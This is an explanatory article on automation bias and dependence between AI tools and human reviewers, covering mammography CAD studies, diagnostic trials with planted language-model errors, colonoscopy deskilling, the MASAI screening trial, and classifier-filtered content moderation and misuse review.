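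Suppose a class contains 50 visible cancers and 50 that are almost hidden. The software misses 10% of the visible ones and 90% of the hidden ones. The reader has the same miss rates and ignores the software's marks. The software misses 50 cancers, 45 of them hidden, and the reader misses 41 of those 50, or 82%. Of the 50 cancers that the software marks, the reader misses 9, or 18%. The researchers would calculate a t(x) of 0.64, the difference between these two rates, even though the software has no influence on the reader.

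Dividing the cancers into finer classes would reduce the problem, but Strigini and colleagues thought it might require larger trials than anyone could run. A more direct test is to have people read the same films without the software. If they miss as many of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the explanation is that those cancers are hard for both people and software to detect. If they miss fewer, the software's output probably influenced the readers who saw it.

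The unaided readings are also needed when t(x) is low. Readers who distrust the software and ignore all its marks have a t(x) of 0, but the marks may still distract them and make them read less accurately than they would alone.

### The same films with and without marks

A British trial had already collected the necessary data. Fifty readers had examined the films of 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader saw every case with and without the computer's prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) found that the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recall) or specificity (the share of healthy patients they do not recall).

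The City researchers obtained the trial's data and separated the cancers the software had marked correctly from those it had missed. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports the reader error rates below for each group.

| Cancers | Missed by readers with marks | Missed by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 12.4% | 14.0% |
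| Software failed to mark it | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| All cancers | 24.2% | 24.7% |

With the marks, readers had an error rate of 59% on the cancers that the software had missed and 12% on those it had detected, a difference of 47 percentage points. The difference was 43 points when the same readers had no marks, so the 47-point difference alone is not strong evidence of automation bias. None of the changes between the two conditions in the table is statistically significant.

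Shared difficulty therefore accounts for most of the dependence in this trial. The dependence factor is about 2.5 when readers see the software's marks and 2.3 when they don't. In Yang and Park's version of the THERP formula, the readings without marks correspond to a share a of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 that THERP assigns to "high" dependence, even though the readers and the software had no contact in those readings.

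Alberdi and colleagues also calculated how much the software's marks could have helped. Without them, readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions, and in 427 of those the software had missed it too. Even readers who acted on every correct mark, and did no worse on the cancers the software left unmarked, would still have missed 14.3% of cancers. The software missed 15 of the 60 cancers, so if its failures had been independent of the readers', that figure would have been about 6%.

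The marks did have some influence. In the same paper, Alberdi and colleagues looked at decisions that changed between a reader's two sessions. On cancers the software had missed, 89 decisions were worse with the software and 73 were better. On cancers it had marked correctly, 113 were worse and 147 were better. The difference between the two groups of cancers is statistically significant, but the net loss on the missed cancers is only 16 decisions out of about 750.

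The effect was clearer and beneficial for healthy patients whose films had no marks. Readers wrongly recalled 9.7% of these patients with the software and 15.5% without it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of marks as reassurance, which is usually right when the patient is healthy but dangerous when the software has missed a cancer.

### The 2004 experiments

The trial contained too few software failures to show how readers respond to them, especially to cancers on films with no marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had marked only other areas on the films in 11 of these cases and nothing in the other nine.

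In Study 1, 20 readers from the original trial examined the set with the software's marks. The researchers did not tell them that the software would fail much more often than before. On average, the readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when they used the software in the original trial.

The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were harder to detect. To find out, they ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers viewed the same films without any marks and recalled 68% of the cancers.

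| Software's output | Number of cancers | Recalled in Study 1, with the software | Recalled in Study 2, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The cancers that the software missed were also hard for human readers to find. Readers without the software missed about 43% of those 20 cancers, compared with 10% of the others. Shared difficulty can explain that gap, because these readers never saw the software's output.

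Readers with the software missed about 61% of the same 20 cancers, 18 percentage points more than readers without it. These misses are omission errors, and the difference between the two groups is the evidence that the software influenced readers. The difference is statistically significant both for the cancers with marks in the wrong place and for those with no marks.

Six experienced readers from Study 2 later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the films. Excluding those six raised average sensitivity to 61% with the software and 73% without it, and the difference remained significant. Readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

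#### How far the comparison can be trusted

The researchers devised Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The table shows that readers in Study 1 also did worse on the ten cancers that the software had marked correctly, recalling 81% of them against 90% in Study 2. That difference is not statistically significant, but it hints that the groups may have differed, because a correct mark should not make a reader miss a cancer.

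The Study 1 readers may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general, or the many false marks may have distracted them. If the nine-point gap reflects a difference between the groups, and the same gap applies to the other cancers, about half of the 18 points would remain as evidence of influence, and about 16 of the 25 points for the unmarked cancers. This rough correction suggests that the raw comparison may overstate the effect. However, 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in Study 2, so the group with the software was not obviously less qualified.

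Some of the unaided readers' success may also have been luck. Nobody in Study 1 recalled two of the cancers that the experts considered undetectable, but six readers in Study 2 recalled one and four recalled the other. A reader can recall a patient who has cancer because a harmless area elsewhere on the film looked suspicious. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked which areas the readers in the original trial had pointed to. Excluding the most obvious cancers, about 13.5% of the recalls of cancer patients were based on the wrong area. The proportion was about the same with and without the software, so these errors did not distort the trial's comparison. They could matter more in a comparison between two groups of readers who differ in how readily they recall patients.

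The high number of software failures also makes the results hard to apply to a clinic. The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about a quarter in the original trial and perhaps a tenth in ordinary use. The readers had learned how reliable it was from the earlier sets and had no reason to expect a change. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

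The dependence factor is a poor summary of these experiments. It is about 1.3 in both studies, which would suggest that the software made no difference, but it stayed about the same because the software's many failures raised the readers' overall miss rate along with the conditional one. The factor also could not exceed 1.5 in this set, because the software missed two out of three cancers. The conditional failure probability, which rose from 43% to 61%, shows the change much more clearly.

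### Why a missing mark can lead to a missed cancer

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that complacency is too simple an explanation. A reader may stop searching early because nothing is marked, or may notice the cancer, feel unsure about it, and treat the missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Readers may also require stronger evidence before recalling anyone for an unmarked area, because a clinic can recall only so many people and the marked areas already account for many of them. Showing the marks only after readers have done their own search might keep them from stopping early but would not necessarily change this stricter standard.

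Researchers who watched readers at work saw some of them use the marks to decide whether to recall a patient. One said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided to recall the patient because of the mark. Others took the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall. Newer AI systems often recommend a diagnosis. This software only marked areas, but these readers were already using it for diagnosis.

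There is less direct evidence that readers searched less carefully. The 2005 paper calls this plausible but reports no sign of it in the trial or the two studies. The 2008 analysis found that readers were less likely to report a cancerous area when the software had not marked it. They may have searched less carefully, or they may have seen the area and dismissed it.

The readers had some reason to rely on a missing mark, given what they had seen. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, one or two patients with cancer had no marks, as did six to 11 healthy patients. At most a quarter of the unmarked patients therefore had cancer, compared with a third of all patients in the trial. In the 2004 set, nine of the 27 unmarked patients, or a third, had cancer. A reader guided by the earlier experience would have been too confident that an unmarked patient was healthy.

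Readers would find it hard to correct such a habit in ordinary practice. Those in the trial examined at least 5,000 mammograms a year in their normal work. If fewer than 1% of patients have cancer and the software marks 90% of cancers, a reader with that workload would meet fewer than five software failures a year, and would not learn at the time which cases those were. Meanwhile, the reader would see thousands of healthy patients, which would confirm that films without marks are usually safe.

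### Readers the software helped and readers it hindered

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial to see whether its average result concealed opposite effects. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the proportion of readers who missed it without the software. They measured a reader's skill, also without the software, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients the reader recalled. They used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how the software's marks changed each reader's chance of recalling each cancer.

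With the software, the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without the software, these six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. With it, they recalled about 26% and lost their advantage.

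The 1.6-point gain was spread over nearly 2,000 decisions and amounts to about 32 more correct recalls, while the 14.5-point loss covered only about 90 decisions and amounts to about 13 fewer. The average therefore hardly changed, even though the software had apparently hindered the readers whose skill is most valuable on difficult cancers.

By itself, the software correctly marked only 27% of the difficult cancers, compared with 82% of the easier ones. These figures are approximate, because they imply 41 correctly marked cancers in total, while another table in the paper gives 45. Either way, the software failed most often on the cancers where readers most needed help, as in the 2003 example.

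The finding about the six skilled readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. They also used the readings made without the software twice, first to identify the most skilled readers and then as the baseline for measuring the software's effect. A reader who did well by luck without the software would therefore look both unusually skilled and hindered by the software. The researchers judged that this problem had little effect on the results, because skill and sensitivity without the software were only weakly related. But that relationship narrowly missed statistical significance, so it does not fully rule out the problem. Taylor's team, using the same trial, had reported no evidence that the software affected more and less able readers differently.

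In the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring each reader's skill over both sets of readings. They found that a mark on a cancer made readers more likely to detect it and to recall the patient, especially when a less accurate reader faced a subtle case. This supports the conclusion that weaker readers benefit. The two analyses differ on which cancers those readers benefit from, perhaps because the 2008 analysis covered only cancers that the software had marked, whereas most of the difficult cancers in the 2013 analysis had no correct mark.

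The results of a large randomised trial were more favourable to the software. Many British screening programmes have two people read each film, and Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* that one reader with CAD could be an alternative. This is compatible with the City group's findings, because software can help with enough ordinary cancers to make up for the harm it does on a few difficult ones. But the trial compared the two arrangements as a whole, so a programme that replaced its second reader with software would still need to find out how often the remaining reader misses the cancers that the software fails to mark.

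## Doctors given wrong advice by newer AI systems

Newer systems often suggest a diagnosis, or the category that determines what happens to the patient next, rather than only marking areas of a film. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when such a suggestion is wrong.

Researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign a category to each of 50 mammograms, and gave them a suggested category for each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group of radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes are from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the average experience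 is from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

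The groups did about equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group chose the correct category only 45.5% of the time. That figure is rough because the group had only five people.

The researchers in this study chose which suggestions to falsify, unlike those in the British trial, so shared difficulty could explain the gap only if they happened to choose much harder mammograms. The AI's influence on the doctors is a more likely explanation. The difference between the two accuracy columns (Strigini and colleagues' t(x)) is about 0.60 for the inexperienced group and 0.37 for the very experienced group.

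However, the radiologists received advice on every reading, so the results don't show how well they would have done alone. Part of the gap may come from good advice helping them, and only the rest from bad advice misleading them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. It is hard to say whether the high error rate widened or narrowed the gap. Radiologists who noticed several errors in one session may have grown more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where errors are rare.

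### Why a wrong category is not the same as a missed cancer

The categories come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale for describing mammogram findings. Category 1 means nothing to report, and category 2 means a harmless finding. A category 3 finding is probably harmless but is usually checked again after some months. A category 4 finding is suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, and a category 5 finding strongly suggests cancer.

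The accuracy figures count all errors alike. Choosing 2 when the answer is 1 is an error, but the patient goes home with either score. Choosing 2 when the answer is 4 could leave a cancer without a biopsy, and choosing 4 when the answer is 2 could send a healthy woman for one. An accuracy of 19.8% therefore does not mean that 80% of cancers were missed by inexperienced radiologists, who were also more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high. These commission errors tend to cause unnecessary tests.

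In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, so their conditional failure probability (the chance of missing a cancer that the AI missed) roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

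This is better evidence of influence than the 2004 comparison between two groups of readers, because the same people read the same films both times. But the study was small and tested only one company's software. Every reader did the unaided round first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the result. Hall (2026) also notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little previous exposure to such AI.

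Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This is direct evidence of less careful searching, which Alberdi and colleagues lacked, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the whole loss of sensitivity. Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

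However, on the 14 cases in which the AI wrongly marked something, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. They had recalled most of these healthy women when working alone, so the films evidently looked suspicious even without the marks. With the AI, readers could inspect the marked area and reject it, and the lack of marks elsewhere may have reassured them.

### Wrong diagnoses from language models

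A doctor checking a language model's diagnosis may have to work through most of the case again, whereas a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked area. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

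Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with advice containing errors.

These averages probably understate the effect of an individual error, because both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the whole difference came from the other three, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 23 points and the share of correct first choices by about 29 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

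The trial had no group without advice, which makes it harder to tell how much the errors misled doctors. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT would probably have scored lower than one who copied a correct answer from it. The trial also had no group without the AI course, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a second randomised trial, which gave both groups some wrong advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The second group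 scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This suggests that wrong advice does less harm when something prompts the doctor to doubt it. But the ratings came from three other language models, which had a good chance of detecting the errors because the researchers had planted them. If a model makes a mistake that the other models share, the traffic light could be green, which would reinforce the error.

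### Doctors who do not follow the machine

Doctors do not always defer to AI. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or used poor prompts, but did not test either explanation. Resisting advice in this way makes a doctor a more independent check on a model's mistakes, but it also reduces the benefit the doctor gets when the model is right.

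Doctors can also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and could see what the first reader had marked. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. The odds that a second reader overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was.

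However, most of this advantage came from rejecting the AI's false marks. Final decisions were still less accurate after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI marked healthy tissue more often.

The results for missed cancers, which Sossavi and colleagues report for AI and human first readers combined, are less reassuring. Second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found (4%). Their overall miss rate was 12%, so the dependence factor (62% divided by 12%) is about 5. Part of this must be because some cancers are hard for both readers to find. The figure also includes pairs of human readers, so replacing the AI with a person would not by itself make the two readings independent.

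### The MASAI trial

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, AI-supported breast screening found more cancers than standard screening, with much less work for radiologists. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard screening or to screening with an AI system called Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, each score covers roughly a tenth of examinations. Examinations with the highest risk went to two radiologists and the rest to one, so about 90% had a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

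A single AI error could therefore weaken the human check in two ways. If Transpara gave a low score to a mammogram with a cancer, the woman lost her second reader, and the remaining reader would probably see no mark on the cancer. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided both problems but did not reduce the number of readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send further cases to a consensus meeting.

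MASAI's results were nevertheless good. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, while the reading workload fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, and they matter because some are cancers that the screening missed.

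| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and describes this as fewer missed cancers. The difference could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure.

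The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, is statistically significant. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

### How screening can improve while its layers become more dependent

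MASAI is compatible with the experiments in which readers were more likely to miss a cancer if the AI had missed it. As in the earlier randomised trial of single reading with CAD, better detection of most cancers can outweigh worse detection of a few.

Suppose 1,000 women with cancer attend screening, and an AI system detects 900 of the cancers and misses 100. The invented figures below compare two readers who work without the AI to one who works with it. Only the researchers see the AI's output for the first two readers.

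| | Two readers without AI | One reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among the 900 cancers the AI detects | 190 | 120 |
| Missed among the 100 cancers the AI misses | 60 | 80 |
| Missed in total | 250 | 200 |
| Conditional failure probability | 60% | 80% |
| Dependence factor | 2.4 | 4.0 |

A health service should prefer the programme with AI because it misses 50 fewer cancers overall, even though its reader is worse at catching the AI's errors. But the service could not claim that the reader would catch most of those errors, because the reader catches only 20 in 100.

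The higher dependence also makes the programme more vulnerable if the AI gets worse. Suppose a software update makes the AI miss 200 cancers that it used to detect, and the reader, seeing no mark, misses 40% of those. The total number of missed cancers rises to about 253, slightly more than the two readers missed without AI. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after an update, and recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on local cases.

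A poor system can go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians find such a failure hard to recognise because they see alerts one patient at a time.

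Researchers could test whether dependence rose in MASAI by running Transpara on the mammograms from the standard arm and identifying the cancers it would have missed. They could then compare how often radiologists found such cancers in each arm. They would have to include interval cancers, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed would otherwise not appear in the data.

### Colonoscopy after doctors have become used to AI

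The doctors discussed so far were using AI, and a separate question is how well doctors work without it once they are used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

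This rate improves while AI is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it into routine use in late 2021.

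The 19 experienced doctors in the study found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

The study's design cannot establish that exposure to AI lowered adenoma detection. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients examined before and after were different people. The mix of patients matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times higher in patients aged 60 or over than in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust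 for unrecorded differences. Sánchez lists seasonal variation and trends over time as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Figures from similar centres that had not introduced AI would help show whether the decline was seasonal, because a seasonal drop should appear there too. Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have become used to prompts and look less carefully without them, which a reminder might correct. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts, grows or disappears. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much that performance declines.

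### Why loss of skill removes the fallback

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output. It describes deskilling as a decline in the ability to do a task independently after prolonged reliance on automation. A hospital that discovers a fault in its AI would normally switch it off and let doctors work as they did before, which assumes that they still have the skills to do so.

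If the Polish figures reflected a real and lasting loss of skill, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 224 of every 1,000 patients, down from 284. Switching the tool off would stop it from influencing their decisions but would not restore the earlier detection rate. A hospital that used records from before it introduced AI to estimate how well its doctors would perform without it would therefore overestimate their performance. Calling in a second doctor would also help less than expected if both were out of practice from using the same tool.

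Loss of skill would also make the problem harder to detect. Taib and colleagues could see the AI's influence because their readers found 71% of the difficult cancers without it. If those readers' unaided sensitivity had already fallen to 39%, the two rounds would have given the same result, and the AI would have appeared harmless. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly audit how well doctors perform without AI, but cautions that nobody yet knows how frequent the audits would need to be or how small a decline they could detect.

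## Content moderators and misuse investigators who see what a model selects

In the breast-screening studies, radiologists could examine every film, including those on which the AI had marked nothing. Content moderators can rarely review everything, because a large social media platform receives far more posts than people could read, so a model selects which ones they see. AI companies select conversations in much the same way for the staff who investigate misuse. A model's verdict can influence these reviewers too, but filtering is the bigger problem because they can't correct the model's errors on posts or conversations they never see.

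### From classifier score to appeal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in 2024 that its software checks posts against its rules and removes most violating content before anyone reports it. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post without human review if it rates the post as almost certain to break the rules. Less certain cases go into a queue for moderators. A post that the software rates as harmless stays up, and no moderator sees it unless something else, such as a user's report, flags it.

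Meta ranks the queue by how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. This is sensible because moderators should deal with the worst posts first, but it is also a milder form of filtering. If the software scores a harmful post too low, moderators may reach it late or not at all. In its explanation, Meta does not mention whether moderators also see a score or a suggested label, which could influence their decisions.

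Users can appeal after Meta acts on their content or account. Meta promises in its March 2026 update, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, that humans will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an outside body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this figure doesn't measure the platforms' general error rate. An appeal gives a removal a second review, often with context that only the author can supply, but when a classifier misses a harmful post that nobody has reported, there is no decision to appeal.

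Many removals now involve no moderator. TikTok removed about 104 million posts in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, citing the company's EU report. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. At Meta, AI already did half of all content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios.

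### Filtering in numbers

Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a platform's rules, and a classifier flags 900 of them. Moderators see only flagged posts, and they confirm 95% of the violating ones.

| What happens to the post | Violating posts |
|---|---|
| The classifier does not flag it | 100 |
| The classifier flags it, but a moderator clears it | 45 |
| A moderator confirms the flag and removes it | 855 |

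The platform misses 145 violating posts, and 100 of those never reached a person.

An analyst who counted the classifier and the moderators as two independent layers would multiply a 10% miss rate by a 5% miss rate and expect 5 missed posts in 1,000. The true number is 29 times higher. The 5% applies only to posts that the classifier flagged. On the posts that it missed, the moderators' conditional failure probability is 100%. The AND gate is also the wrong diagram here, because a violating post stays up if either the classifier or the moderator fails:

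P(missed) = P(classifier misses) + P(classifier flags) × P(moderator clears, given a flag)

= 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

The moderators fail on 14.5% of all violating posts if the posts they never saw count as failures. The dependence factor is therefore 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.145), or about 6.9, the highest value possible with that failure rate.

The moderators therefore provide no second check on violating posts that the classifier misses. If the platform removed everything the classifier flagged, 100 violating posts would stay up instead of 145, and even perfect moderators would leave those 100 up. Halving the classifier's misses, with the same moderators, would reduce the total left up from 145 to about 98.

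Moderators help by reducing wrongful removals. Suppose the classifier also flags 600 innocent posts, and moderators clear 90% of them. The platform then wrongly removes 60 innocent posts instead of 600. An innocent post comes down only if the classifier and the moderator both make a mistake, so the AND gate correctly describes wrongful removals. Moderator review therefore keeps 540 innocent posts online, but it also leaves up 45 violating ones.

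A company could reasonably make that trade, but the moderators' success at preventing wrongful removals would not be evidence that they catch harms the classifier misses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. Moderators are in that position with the 100 unflagged posts.

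### Precision cannot reveal missed posts

Platforms often publish precision, the share of their enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates this share by reviewing samples of content it has already acted on. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

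In the worked example, the platform removes 855 violating posts and 60 innocent ones, so its precision is 93%. If a worse classifier flagged half as many posts of each kind, the platform would remove about 428 violating posts and 30 innocent ones. Its precision would still be 93%, but it would miss about 573 violating posts instead of 145.

TikTok's accuracy figures also don't measure how many violating posts it left up. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) claims an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, TikTok said reviewers or checks had confirmed 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions as correct, according to Social Media Today. If that rate also applied in the first half of 2026, automated systems would have wrongly removed roughly 2.3 million posts, which could be restored on appeal.

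Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, includes views of missed posts. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it, rather than because removal was slow. To measure prevalence, a platform has to sample posts that its classifier did not flag.

### User reports

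A user's report can bring a post to moderators even if the classifier missed it, because the user has seen the post. Suppose users report 40 of the 100 posts that the classifier missed, and moderators review all 40 and confirm 95% of them. The platform then removes 38 more violating posts, and the total missed falls from 145 to 107.

But Meta also uses software to handle user reports. If the software can analyse the reported post, the decision on whether to act is automated, so the software could repeat its original mistake. If it wrongly closes 30 of the 40 reports, moderators see only ten. The reports still help, but they lose most of their benefit, and the total missed is about 136.

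Companies may increasingly use a second model in place of human reviewers. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) says Meta is reportedly sending more of its human review requests to large language models. A different model might catch what the first one missed, especially if it is more capable. It would add less if the two make the same mistakes, so a company would need to test the second model on posts that the first had wrongly passed.

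### How AI developers look for misuse

AI developers have fewer ways than social networks to find misuse that their classifiers miss. Many people may see a harmful post on a social network, and any of them can report it. Often only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and a user who is planning an attack with it has no reason to report it.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists detection methods including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI also responds to user reports and notices from outside the company. Once its systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Context should help them reject false alarms and understand ambiguous requests, but it does not help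 with conversations that no system or person has flagged.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company's misuse classifiers are versions of Claude, its chatbot model. A request that Claude fails to recognise as harmful when answering a user may therefore also get past the classifier. Fine-tuning a classifier for a specific kind of harm could reduce this overlap, but Anthropic would have to measure the overlap to know by how much.

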